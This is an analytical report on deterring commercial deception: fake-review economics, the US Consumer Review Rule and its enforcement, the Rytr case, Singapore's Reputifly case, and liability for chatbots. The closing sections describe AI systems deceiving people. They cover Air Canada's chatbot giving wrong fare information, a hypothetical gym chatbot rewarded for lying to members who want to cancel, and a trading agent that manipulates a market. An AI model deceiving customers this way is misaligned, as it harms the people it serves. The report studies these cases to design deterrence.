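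Test purchases let the agency look for deception without waiting for anyone to come forward. An investigator can buy the AI tutor and test it, or pose as a gym member and ask the chatbot about cancelling. The independent test of Workado's tool shows that this can work well when a company makes a precise claim, because a set of texts of known authorship is enough to check an accuracy figure. But one successful test does not show how much routine testing would raise the probability of detection. Testing the claim that the tutor "raises exam results by a full grade" would also require groups of pupils and a school year, which is a reason to make companies keep their own evidence for such claims. Chatbots need repeated tests. If the gym's chatbot misleads one member in 50, an investigator has a 2% chance of seeing it happen after asking once and about an 87% chance after asking 100 times.

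Mandatory logs would let an agency examine what the chatbot told real customers instead of trying to reproduce it. The Georgetown Law report lists "forensic visibility" among its principles for stronger enforcement. If the logs also recorded the gym's instructions to its chatbot, an investigator could see whether the gym had told it to discourage cancellations or had never checked its answers. This case for logs is based on reasoning, not on any measured effect on deception. Logs are also mostly useful after an investigation has begun, so the agency would still need a reason to open the gym's records if no member had complained.

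## Fake reviews and the US rule against them

Shoppers can rarely tell a fake review from a real one, so they are unlikely to complain about it. But researchers know a fair amount about how much sellers earn from fake reviews, because many sellers recruit reviewers in Facebook groups that researchers can observe. Since October 2024, companies that use fake reviews in the United States have risked civil penalties under a rule written specifically to address such reviews.

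### What sellers gain from fake reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon sellers who bought reviews through these groups. A seller posts a picture of the product and asks for reviewers. An interested member messages the seller privately, buys the product on Amazon like any other customer and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price, sales tax and PayPal fee through PayPal, and sometimes adds a commission. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which uses the same kind of data, counted about 23 such groups a day between March and October 2020. The researchers saw Amazon sellers buy only positive reviews there.

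Research assistants picked about 1,500 products at random from the groups, and He and colleagues tracked each product's reviews, ratings, prices, advertising and sales rank on Amazon. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio note in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, their overview of the work, that some of the products already had many reviews and high ratings. After a seller bought reviews, the product's average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time.

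When sales rise after a seller buys reviews, the cause may instead be a price cut or advertising in the same week. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews far more aggressively than usual. Sellers who bought reviews in that period had the same plans as those who bought them at other times but lost much of the benefit, so they served as a comparison group. The comparison showed that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

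Sherry He and colleagues found that when sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. They conclude that the sellers who buy fake reviews mostly have low-quality products, and that customers are worse off. In principle, buying reviews could be harmless. A good new product with no reviews has trouble attracting its first customers, so its seller might buy a few reviews much as it would buy an advertisement.

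Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. By then, much of the short-lived boost was over and the seller had made its profit.

A hypothetical example shows how much the delay matters. A seller charges $25 for a phone stand, pays Amazon $7 in fees and spends $8 on making and shipping the stand, so an honest sale earns $10. On a sale to a paid reviewer, the seller receives $18 after fees, pays out $30 (the price, $2 of tax, and $3 for PayPal fees and commission) and still spends $8 on the stand. Each review therefore costs the seller $20, and 50 reviews cost $1,000. If the reviews bring in five extra sales a day for 60 days before the effect fades, they add $3,000 in profit, which leaves the seller $2,000 ahead.

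If Amazon deletes the reviews on day 100, the deletion takes nothing from the seller. If it deletes them all on day 20, the seller breaks even, because the extra sales have earned the $1,000 that the reviews cost. If it deletes them all any earlier, the seller loses money. A platform that deleted fake reviews fast enough could therefore make buying them unprofitable without a fine.

### How platforms can find them, and what AI changes

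Paid reviewers try to sound like ordinary customers, and they did so long before language models could help them. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* therefore looks at who reviewed which products. One of the researchers explained in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews* that sellers who buy fake reviews have to get them from a fairly small number of people, so the same reviewers appear on otherwise unrelated products. The researcher said this pattern identifies these sellers with high accuracy.

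If two products each have 100 reviews, written by people drawn at random from a million active reviewers, they will share 0.01 reviewers on average (100 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000). If both sellers bought 50 of their reviews from the same 1,000 members of a Facebook group, the products will share about 2.5 reviewers (50 × 50 ÷ 1,000), or 250 times as many. A platform has to allow for ordinary overlap, because someone who buys one phone accessory often buys another, but a large cluster of shared reviewers is still hard to explain innocently.

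The network method should still work when a language model writes the reviews, because it ignores the wording. Detection based on the text is less reliable. Workado's detector did little better than chance in independent tests, and reviews are short, so any detector has little text to analyze. A seller can evade the network method by using each account only once, but then needs a new account for every review.

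AI also lowers the cost of fake reviews, by an amount that depends on the site. A language model can write 50 short reviews for less than a dollar. On Amazon that saves the phone-stand seller very little, because most of the $20 per review goes on a real purchase that makes the review look genuine, and the reviewer writes the text in return for a free stand. A site that accepts reviews from anyone with an account requires no purchase. Suppose the seller also uses such a site, where each review costs $1, nearly all of it for the account. Fifty reviews then cost $50 instead of $1,000, and the extra sales cover that on the first day. Deletion on day 20, which wiped out the profit from the bought reviews, would still leave the seller $950 ahead.

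Cheap fake reviews also tempt sellers who previously had no reason to cheat. If 50 fake reviews would bring a small shop only $800 of extra profit, buying them at $20 each loses $200, while generating them at $1 each makes $750. The data from the Facebook groups date from 2020, before sellers had language models that could write fake reviews well, so they can't show how many shops have started cheating for this reason.

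### What the rule bans

Before the FTC had a specific rule against fake reviews, it could treat them as a deceptive practice, but a first offence generally carried no civil penalty. In 2022 the online fashion retailer Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million to settle allegations that it had kept reviews of fewer than four stars off its website. According to the FTC (2022), the payment was for the harm to consumers and was not a punishment.

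The Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, usually called the Consumer Review Rule, took effect on 21 October 2024. It allows the FTC to go to federal court and ask for civil penalties the first time a company breaks it. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) sets out six banned practices:

- writing, selling, buying or spreading reviews and testimonials by people who do not exist, who never used the product, or whose real experience was different
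- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
- posting reviews by the company's own officers or managers without disclosing the connection, or getting undisclosed reviews from staff and relatives in certain ways
- running a review website that falsely claims to be independent
- suppressing negative reviews, either with threats or by hiding them while claiming that the remaining reviews represent all or most of those submitted
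- buying or selling fake followers, views and other signs of popularity on social media

The rule forbids a business to create a review that misrepresents "that the reviewer or testimonialist exists". It does not mention artificial intelligence, but it applies however the business creates the review. A hotel owner who has a language model write reviews from two hundred invented guests breaks the rule two hundred times. Revision Legal's *FTC clamps down on false and misleading customer reviews*, a law firm's summary, lists AI-generated reviews among the banned ones. But a guest who has a language model tidy up her account of her stay does not break the rule, because she exists, she stayed at the hotel and the opinion is hers.

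A different part of the rule covers refunds for five-star reviews. It bans sellers from offering compensation for a review "expressing a particular sentiment", whether or not the review is true. The seller's offer therefore breaks the rule even though the reviewer in the Facebook group is a real person who has received the phone stand and may like it.

The rule's knowledge requirement depends on what the business did. A business that writes or sells a fake review violates the rule without further proof of its state of mind. A business that buys one violates the provision on fake reviews only if it "knew or should have known" that the review was false. If the hotel owner hires a marketing agency that promises 200 positive reviews within a week, the owner should probably have known that they were fake. The agency can't use ignorance as a defence, because it created and sold the reviews.

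Civil penalties also require a knowing violation. Under the FTC Act, a court can fairly infer that knowledge from the circumstances, so a company can't escape a penalty by saying that nobody there had read the rule. The requirement gives the most protection to companies that miss the rule's finer points, for example when a manager asks staff for reviews but forgets to tell them to disclose where they work.

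Websites that merely host reviews are exempt from the ban on fake ones, so Amazon does not break it when a seller's fake reviews appear on its site, however long it takes to remove them. Amazon therefore faces no fine under the rule for the 100-day delay, which matters so much to the seller's profit.

The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation when the FTC sent its warning letters in December 2025, and National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) still put it at over $53,000 in May 2026. The total fine depends heavily on whether a court counts each review, each product or each misled customer as a violation.

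### The first two years of enforcement

For more than a year after the rule took effect, the FTC announced hardly any action under it. On 22 December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies, without publishing their names. In the letter template, FTC staff state that they have reason to believe the company is breaking the rule, but that this is not a formal finding. They give the company five business days to explain what it will do. Their example of the conduct involved is a business that paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family.

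A letter carries no fine, but it raises the expected penalty for continuing to break the rule. It opens with "As you know" and has the full text of the rule attached, so a recipient that continues would struggle to deny that its violations were knowing.

In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed consent order, a binding settlement, with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children and teenagers grow taller. Most of the complaint concerned that claim. It also alleged that the company had broken the rule by offering customers incentives for five-star reviews, having employees post fake reviews, and using invented profiles to praise itself on its own social media pages. The case could not produce a civil penalty for breaking the rule, because only a court can impose one and the FTC used its internal administrative procedure instead of suing.

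In the FTC's next case, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026, after the FTC referred the matter to the department. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the complaint describes a home repair business that employed no repair technicians. It allegedly created listings for fictitious local firms, took calls through overseas staff who pretended to be nearby, charged a fee and then tried to find someone to do the work. The owner, employees and relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews, used photographs of real people to make them convincing, and bought more reviews from outside. The suit alleges violations of the Consumer Review Rule and seeks civil penalties. Minnesota filed a similar suit at the same time.

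Two further suits followed in October. At the request of the FTC (2026), a federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The agency alleged that the company had misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. The allegations also covered deceptive reviews. Ten days later the FTC (2026) announced that it was suing the operators of GovAssist and Entry, websites that sold help with passports and visas, over deceptive advertising and fake reviews. The agency says the operators used search advertisements to pass the sites off as the government or its partners. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Phony visa application and passport sites face U.S. government crackdown* that the sites took in at least $40 million. The FTC had already banned their founder, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance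 business after a data breach at an earlier company.

In November, the fast-fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay the largest sum, $100 million, over allegations about late deliveries, poor customer service, suppliers, the origin of its cotton, and reviews. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), SHEIN's software allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening, which delayed or blocked them. SHEIN also allegedly suppressed reviews by customers who had returned their purchases, who are presumably among the least satisfied.

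News reports have called the $100 million a fine, but the FTC says it will use the money for redress. If direct refunds turn out to be impractical, the agency can spend it on other relief for consumers, and anything left over goes to the Treasury. SHEIN neither admits nor denies the allegations, and on 3 December a judge had still to sign the order, according to Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*

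| Action | Was the rule charged? | Money | AI in the reported allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten warning letters, December 2025 | Cited as a warning | None | Conduct not public |
| TruHeight, April 2026 | Yes | No civil penalty | None |
| Premium Home Service, May 2026 | Yes | Civil penalties sought | None |
| Digital Forensics, October 2026 | Unclear | None at filing; business halted temporarily | None |
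| GovAssist and Entry, October 2026 | Unclear | None at filing | None |
| SHEIN, November 2026 | Unclear | $100 million for redress, awaiting a judge | None; automated screening by rating and keyword |

Accounts of the last three cases do not make clear whether the FTC charged violations of the review rule or relied on its general power over deception. In SHEIN's case, Richards names only a rule on shipping times. More than two years after the review rule took effect, none of these actions had yet led to a civil penalty for fake reviews.

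None of them is about AI-written reviews either. Two slightly older FTC cases did involve AI companies. One was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce reviews for its users, which raises the separate question of whether a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do. The other was against Sitejabber, which Courthouse News describes as an AI-enabled review platform. Sitejabber asked shoppers for ratings when they made a purchase, before they had received anything, and displayed those ratings as if they were about the product. Without them, one business would have averaged 2.19 stars, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC charges consumer review platform with misrepresenting product reviews*. The deception did not require AI or fall under the review rule, and the case ended in an order with no payment.

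All five companies that the FTC pursued after the warning letters were also accused of something that customers could notice more easily than a fake review. Tens of thousands of SHEIN's customers reported parcels that came late or never came. People who paid Premium Home Service waited for a technician. Sextortion victims could tell whether the blackmail had stopped. The agency may well have found the fake reviews only because it was already looking at the company for another reason. A seller of decent phone stands who buys reviews but delivers on time and gives refunds readily is much less likely to attract an investigation, as is a pleasant hotel with two hundred reviews from invented guests.

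### Whether the penalty makes fake reviews unprofitable

The phone-stand seller gained $2,000 by buying 50 reviews, and would have gained $2,950 if it could have generated them for $1 each. The break-even probability depends on how much the seller could lose.

| What the seller loses if sanctioned | Break-even, bought reviews | Break-even, AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| $53,088 (one violation at the maximum) | 3.8% | 5.6% |
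| $100,000 (everything the seller owns) | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| $2,654,400 (50 violations at the maximum) | 0.08% | 0.11% |

If a court counted every review as a violation and imposed the maximum penalty each time, the seller would do better to stay honest even if only one cheat in a thousand were caught, though AI-written reviews would still be barely profitable at that rate. But few small sellers have $2.7 million, and the FTC Act tells courts to consider a defendant's ability to pay. For a seller worth $100,000, the middle row is the realistic one.

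The FTC's caseload gives a rough ceiling on the agency's own contribution to the probability of detection. If the 1,500 or so products in He and colleagues' sample were the only ones in the country with fake reviews, and each had a different seller, five cases in two years would mean that the FTC pursued one seller in 300, or about 0.3%. The real share must be far smaller, because the sample covered only some of the sellers on one platform who used one method of buying reviews. State attorneys general add to the probability of detection, as do the class actions that customers have filed in Florida, California and Illinois, according to National Law Review. Even if those made detection five times as likely, at 1.7%, the seller worth $100,000 would still gain more from fake reviews than it could expect to lose.

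The seller also has no reason to stop after one campaign. If it runs 20 campaigns before anyone catches it, it gains $40,000, while the most it can lose is still about $100,000. The break-even probability therefore rises from 2% to 40%. A court could count 1,000 violations instead of 50, but the seller's assets would already be exhausted by the second. If the seller is abroad and keeps its money there, the US may be unable to collect a penalty, and the main threat is that Amazon closes its account.

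SHEIN can certainly pay $100 million, so the concern is whether that sum is large enough to deter it. Its 2025 revenue was $41.9 billion, and the payment is about 0.24% of that, or about 21 hours of sales. If SHEIN earned 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales (an assumption), $500 million of additional sales, about 1.2% of a year's revenue, would have covered the whole payment. Nobody has published an estimate of what the alleged deceptions earned, and they covered much more than reviews, so it is impossible to say whether SHEIN gained more than it paid. But if it did, the conduct would have been profitable even if detection had been certain.

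The order may burden SHEIN more than the payment does. SHEIN must stop suppressing negative reviews and reviews from customers who returned items, file compliance reports for six years and let the FTC monitor it for 15 years. If honest ratings lower its sales, it will lose that revenue every year.

### Whether the rule has reduced fake reviews

Neither *The Market for Fake Reviews* nor the network study can show whether the rule works, because both use data collected about four years before it took effect. The ten letters and five cases might have deterred thousands of sellers or none, so the enforcement record can't show whether the rule works either.

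The rule's effect would be difficult to measure even with new data. Platforms might delete more reviews because there were more fake ones or because they had got better at finding them. Researchers could return to the Facebook groups and check whether fewer sellers were asking for reviews after October 2024, but a fall might only mean that sellers had moved to other apps or replaced paid reviewers with a language model. Sellers using a language model could post more fake reviews even as the groups emptied. Comparing American sellers with sellers in other countries would help to separate the effect of the rule from that of changes in technology, but Britain would be a poor comparison because its regulator has also been investigating fake reviews.

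The most useful evidence might come from repeating He and colleagues' test of what happens when sellers stop buying reviews. If the rule made many sellers stop at about the same time, their average ratings should have fallen and their one-star reviews increased over the following months, as happened when individual sellers stopped in the original study.

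## Rytr and the question of who is responsible

The company that supplies the software a seller uses to generate fake reviews may be much easier to find than the seller. In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against one such supplier, Rytr. Some subscribers to its AI writing service had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC finalised a settlement with Rytr that December, then cancelled it a year later and declared that Rytr had not broken the law.

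### What Rytr's tool did

Rytr's service wrote text for 43 purposes, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of them was "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a few keywords and received up to three reviews to copy. A subscription cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text of every kind. The whole service earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

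The software made up details that users had not entered. It turned the words "this product" and "dog shampoo" into a review by a thrilled owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. A user who entered a few words about a roof inspection got a testimonial written as if by a "roofer by trade" who had been a client for over two years.

The FTC counted 630 subscribers who had generated more than 100 reviews each, 114 who had generated more than 1,000, and 24 who had generated more than 10,000. One subscriber produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 68 seconds.

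The FTC mainly charged Rytr with giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. It did not accuse Rytr of deceiving anyone itself. Under the means and instrumentalities doctrine, a company that supplies others with the tools for deceiving the public also breaks the law. It goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which falsely labelled its clothes as wool. The company argued that it had fooled nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

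The FTC also charged Rytr with an unfair practice. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency argued that shoppers could not tell Rytr's reviews from real ones and that the feature had essentially no legitimate use, so it had no benefits to outweigh the harm.

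Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 required no payment, but it banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" reviews. Rytr could keep its general writing tools, though a user could presumably generate reviews with those too. If Rytr breached the order, it would risk civil penalties.

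### Two dissents and a reversal

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to two narrow groups of suppliers. Some sold a product that was deceptive in itself or had no honest use, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries in shops. Others made false claims that people further down the chain repeated to consumers, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do. Rytr had made no false claim, and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. Ferguson wrote that if the possibility of misuse were enough, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too.

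Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a tool with both honest and dishonest uses can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the tool to deceive. His example was the clockmaker Waltham Watch, which licensed its trademark to a company that passed off other clocks as Waltham's. A court held Waltham liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing. Ferguson found the same principle in copyright law. The Supreme Court cleared Sony's Betamax video recorder, which had lawful uses even though people could also use it to copy broadcasts illegally. It ruled against Grokster, which had distributed file-sharing software to promote piracy. Ferguson would have considered supporting the Rytr case if the tool had no legitimate use, but he had seen no evidence of that.

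Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, concentrated on the unfairness charge. She argued that the injury was speculative because the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts, and that users decided on the tone, the edits and whether to post. She also argued that inaccurate drafts could even help. For example, a dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduced shedding may remember that her own dog has been shedding more, and add that to her review.

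Holyoak also distrusted settlements as a way of making law. A company that settles does not test the agency's theory in court, but the settlement still deters other companies, which change their behaviour for fear of being next, whether or not the theory is right.

Outside groups were similarly divided. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that tolerate or facilitate them, face too few consequences. The software industry association SIIA objected in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the case relied on speculative harm and lacked facts showing any wrongdoing.

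In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan directing the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, and Commissioner Mark Meador set the Rytr order aside with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. The commissioners' reasons, in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, closely follow the dissents. They said the complaint did not show that Rytr knew of any deception or that anybody had published the reviews. They concluded that an order that corrects no violation cannot benefit the public, so any burden it puts on innovation is undue.

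The original case cited no published reviews, which is a serious weakness. The agency had some of Rytr's drafts, and if users posted them unedited, it could have searched for the same sentences online. But the dissenters' description of the tool as a drafting aid doesn't fit its heaviest users, because a person describing their own house move wouldn't need 83,000 drafts. The set-aside order also claims that the complaint acknowledged honest uses, such as producing a first draft for the user to edit. But the passage it cites says only that the service generates genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort.

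No court ruled on the theory, so a future commission could try it again. For now, a company that sells a similar tool in the United States has little reason to fear the FTC unless the agency can show that the company knew what its customers were doing.

### Tracing a review and proving what the supplier knew

Attribution means establishing which person or company is responsible for a deception. In a case like Rytr's, an agency has to trace a false review to the account that produced it, show what each company involved knew, and decide how to divide responsibility among them. A separate problem arises when a system misleads people even though nobody told it to.

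Reviews written with Rytr were hard to trace because users copied the text by hand and posted it elsewhere. A review on Google shows the reviewer's name but not the software used to write it. An investigator can search for reviews that match the supplier's records, or start from a suspicious review and ask the website who posted it. The first method can fail if the user lightly edited the text, and the second can fail if the user posted under someone else's identity. CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) reports that the owner of Lambency Detailing, a Singapore car-care business, admitted posting five-star reviews for two years using its customers' information without their knowledge.

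The same regulator, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS), announced a much larger case in September 2026. Julian Tung, the sole director of Reputifly, had allegedly sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral directors, hair studios and restaurants. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), packages cost between $139 and $219. Tung used generative AI to write the reviews, varying the style and adding local details and small imperfections. He then paid people he had recruited on Telegram to post them.

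Reputifly's dashboard linked clients to screenshots of the fake reviews posted for them. A record like that connects the client, the text and the published review, a connection the FTC could not show for Rytr. It was also easy to tell what Tung knew. He told the people posting reviews to avoid duplicates, which would have raised the risk of detection, and offered to replace up to 30% of a client's reviews if a platform removed them. He has since admitted aiding and abetting the unfair practices.

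Whether Rytr had the required knowledge is harder to judge because Ferguson uses two standards. In one passage he would hold a supplier liable if it has "reason to know" of the deception. In another he says the government must show that the supplier "knew". Under the second standard, a company that had never looked at its usage records could escape liability even if its database held 83,000 reviews from one account, which gives suppliers a reason not to look. Under the first, a number like that might be enough to make the company liable, particularly if the same subscriber also reviewed moving companies in cities across the country.

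Singapore's regulator acted against both the buyers and the provider of fake reviews. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), 45 of the first 47 businesses investigated admitted buying reviews. The 45 must remove the reviews and display a public apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The other two refused the regulator's terms and remain under investigation. Tung must apologise on Reputifly's website and has volunteered to give his proceeds from the reviews to charity.

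Neither news report mentions a fine, and giving up the proceeds, like any repayment of gains, is too weak a deterrent on its own. The apologies probably hurt more, since a funeral director that has to tell grieving families at the door that it bought its five-star reviews may lose more than a few hundred dollars' worth of business. The regulator also promised to look favourably on other buyers and sellers who come forward before it starts investigating them, which raises the chance of detection at almost no cost.

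### How dividing responsibility weakens a fine

An AI tool often involves at least three parties: a developer that makes the language model, a toolmaker that builds a product on it, and a business that uses the product with its customers. The developer may know only that someone is requesting text from its model. The toolmaker sees what each account requests but may not see how the output is used. The business knows whether the output is true, but it may be one of thousands of users and have few assets.

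Suppose the gym bought its chatbot from a vendor that built it on a developer's model. False answers about cancelling earn the gym $180,000 from members who stay. The vendor earns an extra $15,000 in fees and the developer $5,000 for use of the model. The fine is $4 million and the detection probability is 5%, so the expected penalty is $200,000, the same as the three companies' combined gain. The table shows what each of them can expect to pay under different rules.

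| Rule | Gym | Vendor | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gain from the deception* | *$180,000* | *$15,000* | *$5,000* | *$200,000* |
| The gym pays the whole fine | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Each pays a third | $66,667 | $66,667 | $66,667 | $200,000 |
| Each pays a third, but only if the agency proves its share of the blame (40% chance for each) | $26,667 | $26,667 | $26,667 | $80,000 |
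| Those proven responsible pay the whole fine between them (40% chance for each) | $52,267 | $52,267 | $52,267 | $156,800 |

If the gym pays the whole fine, the deception costs it $20,000 more than it gains. If the three companies split the fine equally, the gym still gains about $113,000, while the vendor and developer face penalties many times larger than what they earned. In principle, the vendor and developer could break even by charging the gym about $113,000 more between them, but that would take all of the gym's remaining profit, so the deception would again earn it nothing. Dividing a fine therefore doesn't weaken deterrence if the companies can foresee the fine and easily bargain over it. In practice, the gym signs the vendor's standard contract, and the price doesn't account for a lie that nobody expects.

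Disputes over blame weaken deterrence more, because no contract can make up for them. The gym says the vendor configured the chatbot badly, the vendor blames the model, and the developer says it had never heard of the gym. If the agency can prove its case against each company only 40% of the time, the detection probability for each falls from 5% to 2%, and the total expected penalty falls to $80,000. The three companies then gain $120,000 between them.

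Most of this problem goes away if the agency can collect the whole fine from any company it can prove responsible. If the chances of proof are independent, the agency has a 78% chance of proving at least one company responsible. The total expected penalty rises to $156,800, which is still less than the companies gain. A simpler rule names one party in advance and holds it responsible for the others, so nobody has to argue about who caused what.

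### The case for and against fining the supplier

When a tool's users are numerous and hard to find, the supplier is the obvious party to pursue. Rytr had 630 subscribers who had each generated more than 100 reviews. At its 2025 rate of 49 consumer protection cases a year, the FTC would have needed nearly 13 years to pursue each of them separately. Investigators can find a supplier because it has to advertise for customers. The same reasoning is the basis for holding telephone carriers responsible for illegal calls they transmit.

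It would also take a much smaller fine to deter suppliers than sellers, because suppliers earn so little from each deception. The seller of phone stands made $2,950 from 50 AI-written reviews, so at a 5% chance of detection, only a fine of more than $59,000 would make the reviews unprofitable. If the supplier earned one month's $29 subscription from that seller, a fine of more than $580 per dishonest customer would make serving them unprofitable. Even if all 630 of Rytr's heavier users had paid $29 every month, they would have brought in about $219,000 a year, less than 6% of the company's revenue.

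The case against starts from the same fact. A supplier also earns little from its honest users, so it will drop a feature they find useful at the first sign of legal trouble. Suppose 10,000 people use a drafting tool for genuine reviews, and each would pay $3 a month more than the subscription costs. If the tool disappears, they lose $360,000 a year in value, and none of that loss appears in the supplier's accounts. Rytr stopped offering its review feature before the FTC announced the case. It paid no fine, but its honest users, however many there were, lost the feature.

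Dishonest users can also switch to other tools. A general chatbot will write a product review, and if a seller runs an openly available model on their own computer, there is no supplier for an agency to fine. Shutting down a review-writing feature therefore hinders dishonest users less than it would have in 2021, when there were fewer alternatives.

Someone like Tung is harder to replace because he also supplied the accounts that posted the reviews, through people he paid on Telegram. Accounts are the main expense on sites that require no purchase, so fining suppliers of fake reviewers would make cheating there more expensive, and it would disrupt almost no honest use. Catching a supplier can also expose the buyers, as in Singapore, where one supplier led the regulator to about 100 businesses. An agency could use a toolmaker's records in the same way without holding the toolmaker liable.

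For tools with mixed uses, a narrower duty would meet part of Ferguson's objection. The law could require a supplier to limit or investigate accounts with implausible volumes, and fine it only for failing to do so. Suppliers would then no longer benefit from not checking how their tools are used. A limit of 100 reviews a month per account would hardly affect an honest person who reviews two products a week, since that person needs almost a year to reach 100. The subscriber who generated 39,200 reviews in a month would have needed 392 accounts. Determined cheats could still open that many, but 392 accounts generating reviews on the same subject are easier to notice than one.

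### When a chatbot misleads people on its own

Rytr's subscribers at least asked for reviews, whereas a chatbot can mislead customers without anyone having intended it.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia dealt with such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page on the same website, the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months trying to get the money. An Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

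Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because in effect it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answers were accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

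Rivers reached this result without learning how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. Treating the company as responsible for everything on its website meant that nobody had to show who had built the chatbot, why it gave the wrong answer or whether anyone intended it to. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, though, and the claimant still had to prove that the company had been careless.

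As deterrence, the award was tiny. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. If the airline had kept the whole C$650.88 as profit each time the chatbot gave this answer, the break-even probability would have been 80%. Four out of five misled customers would have had to go to the tribunal and win before the wrong answer cost the airline more than it earned. Few people would pursue a refund for over a year, as Moffatt did. (The real profit was lower, because some of the money was tax and Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.)

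The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar view of responsibility but can impose much larger fines. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. It says they should test an agent before using it, have a person check its work regularly and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. A business that breaks consumer law may be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

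The guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA advises businesses to test and monitor their agents, but says they are still ultimately responsible if an agent does something illegal. Singapore's regulator took the same position on ordinary software when a retailer said that its misleading website design came from an overseas vendor's template. The regulator replied that this did not excuse the retailer, according to The Star's *Three Singapore retailers caught using misleading website features* (2026).

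Holding the deployer responsible has clear advantages. Customers know which gym they joined, and the gym keeps the fees from members who stay. It can also read the conversations and choose a better vendor. But the vendor may be able to fix a fault more cheaply. Suppose a vendor sells the same chatbot to 500 gyms and could correct its answers about cancelling for $10,000. If each gym has to find the error itself at a cost of $2,000, the total is $1 million, and some gyms will risk a fine instead. A large chain can insist on a contract that makes the vendor pay for such mistakes. A single gym probably can't, so for small deployers there is a good case for letting the agency pursue the vendor as well.

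### Penalties aimed at the AI agent

In *"Hard AI Crime"* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor ask whether the law could deter the AI itself. They consider an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designers' best efforts. The designers did not intend the crime and a machine cannot deserve blame, so criminal law cannot legitimately punish either. Nerantzi and Sartor propose sanctioning the AI purely to deter it, without assigning blame. An agent that chooses actions by their costs and benefits resembles Becker's rational offender more closely than most humans do, and it can be deterred if it treats the sanction as a cost.

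A sanction can deter an AI agent only if it affects how the agent chooses. The vendor could train the gym's chatbot by giving it one point for every member it persuades to stay. If honest answers keep 20 of every 100 members who want to cancel, and false ones keep 50, the training favours lying. If the vendor then checks 10% of the conversations and deducts five points for each false answer it finds, lying to all 100 members earns 50 points and loses 50 on average, while honesty still earns 20. At that rate of checking, any deduction above three points makes honesty score higher on average.

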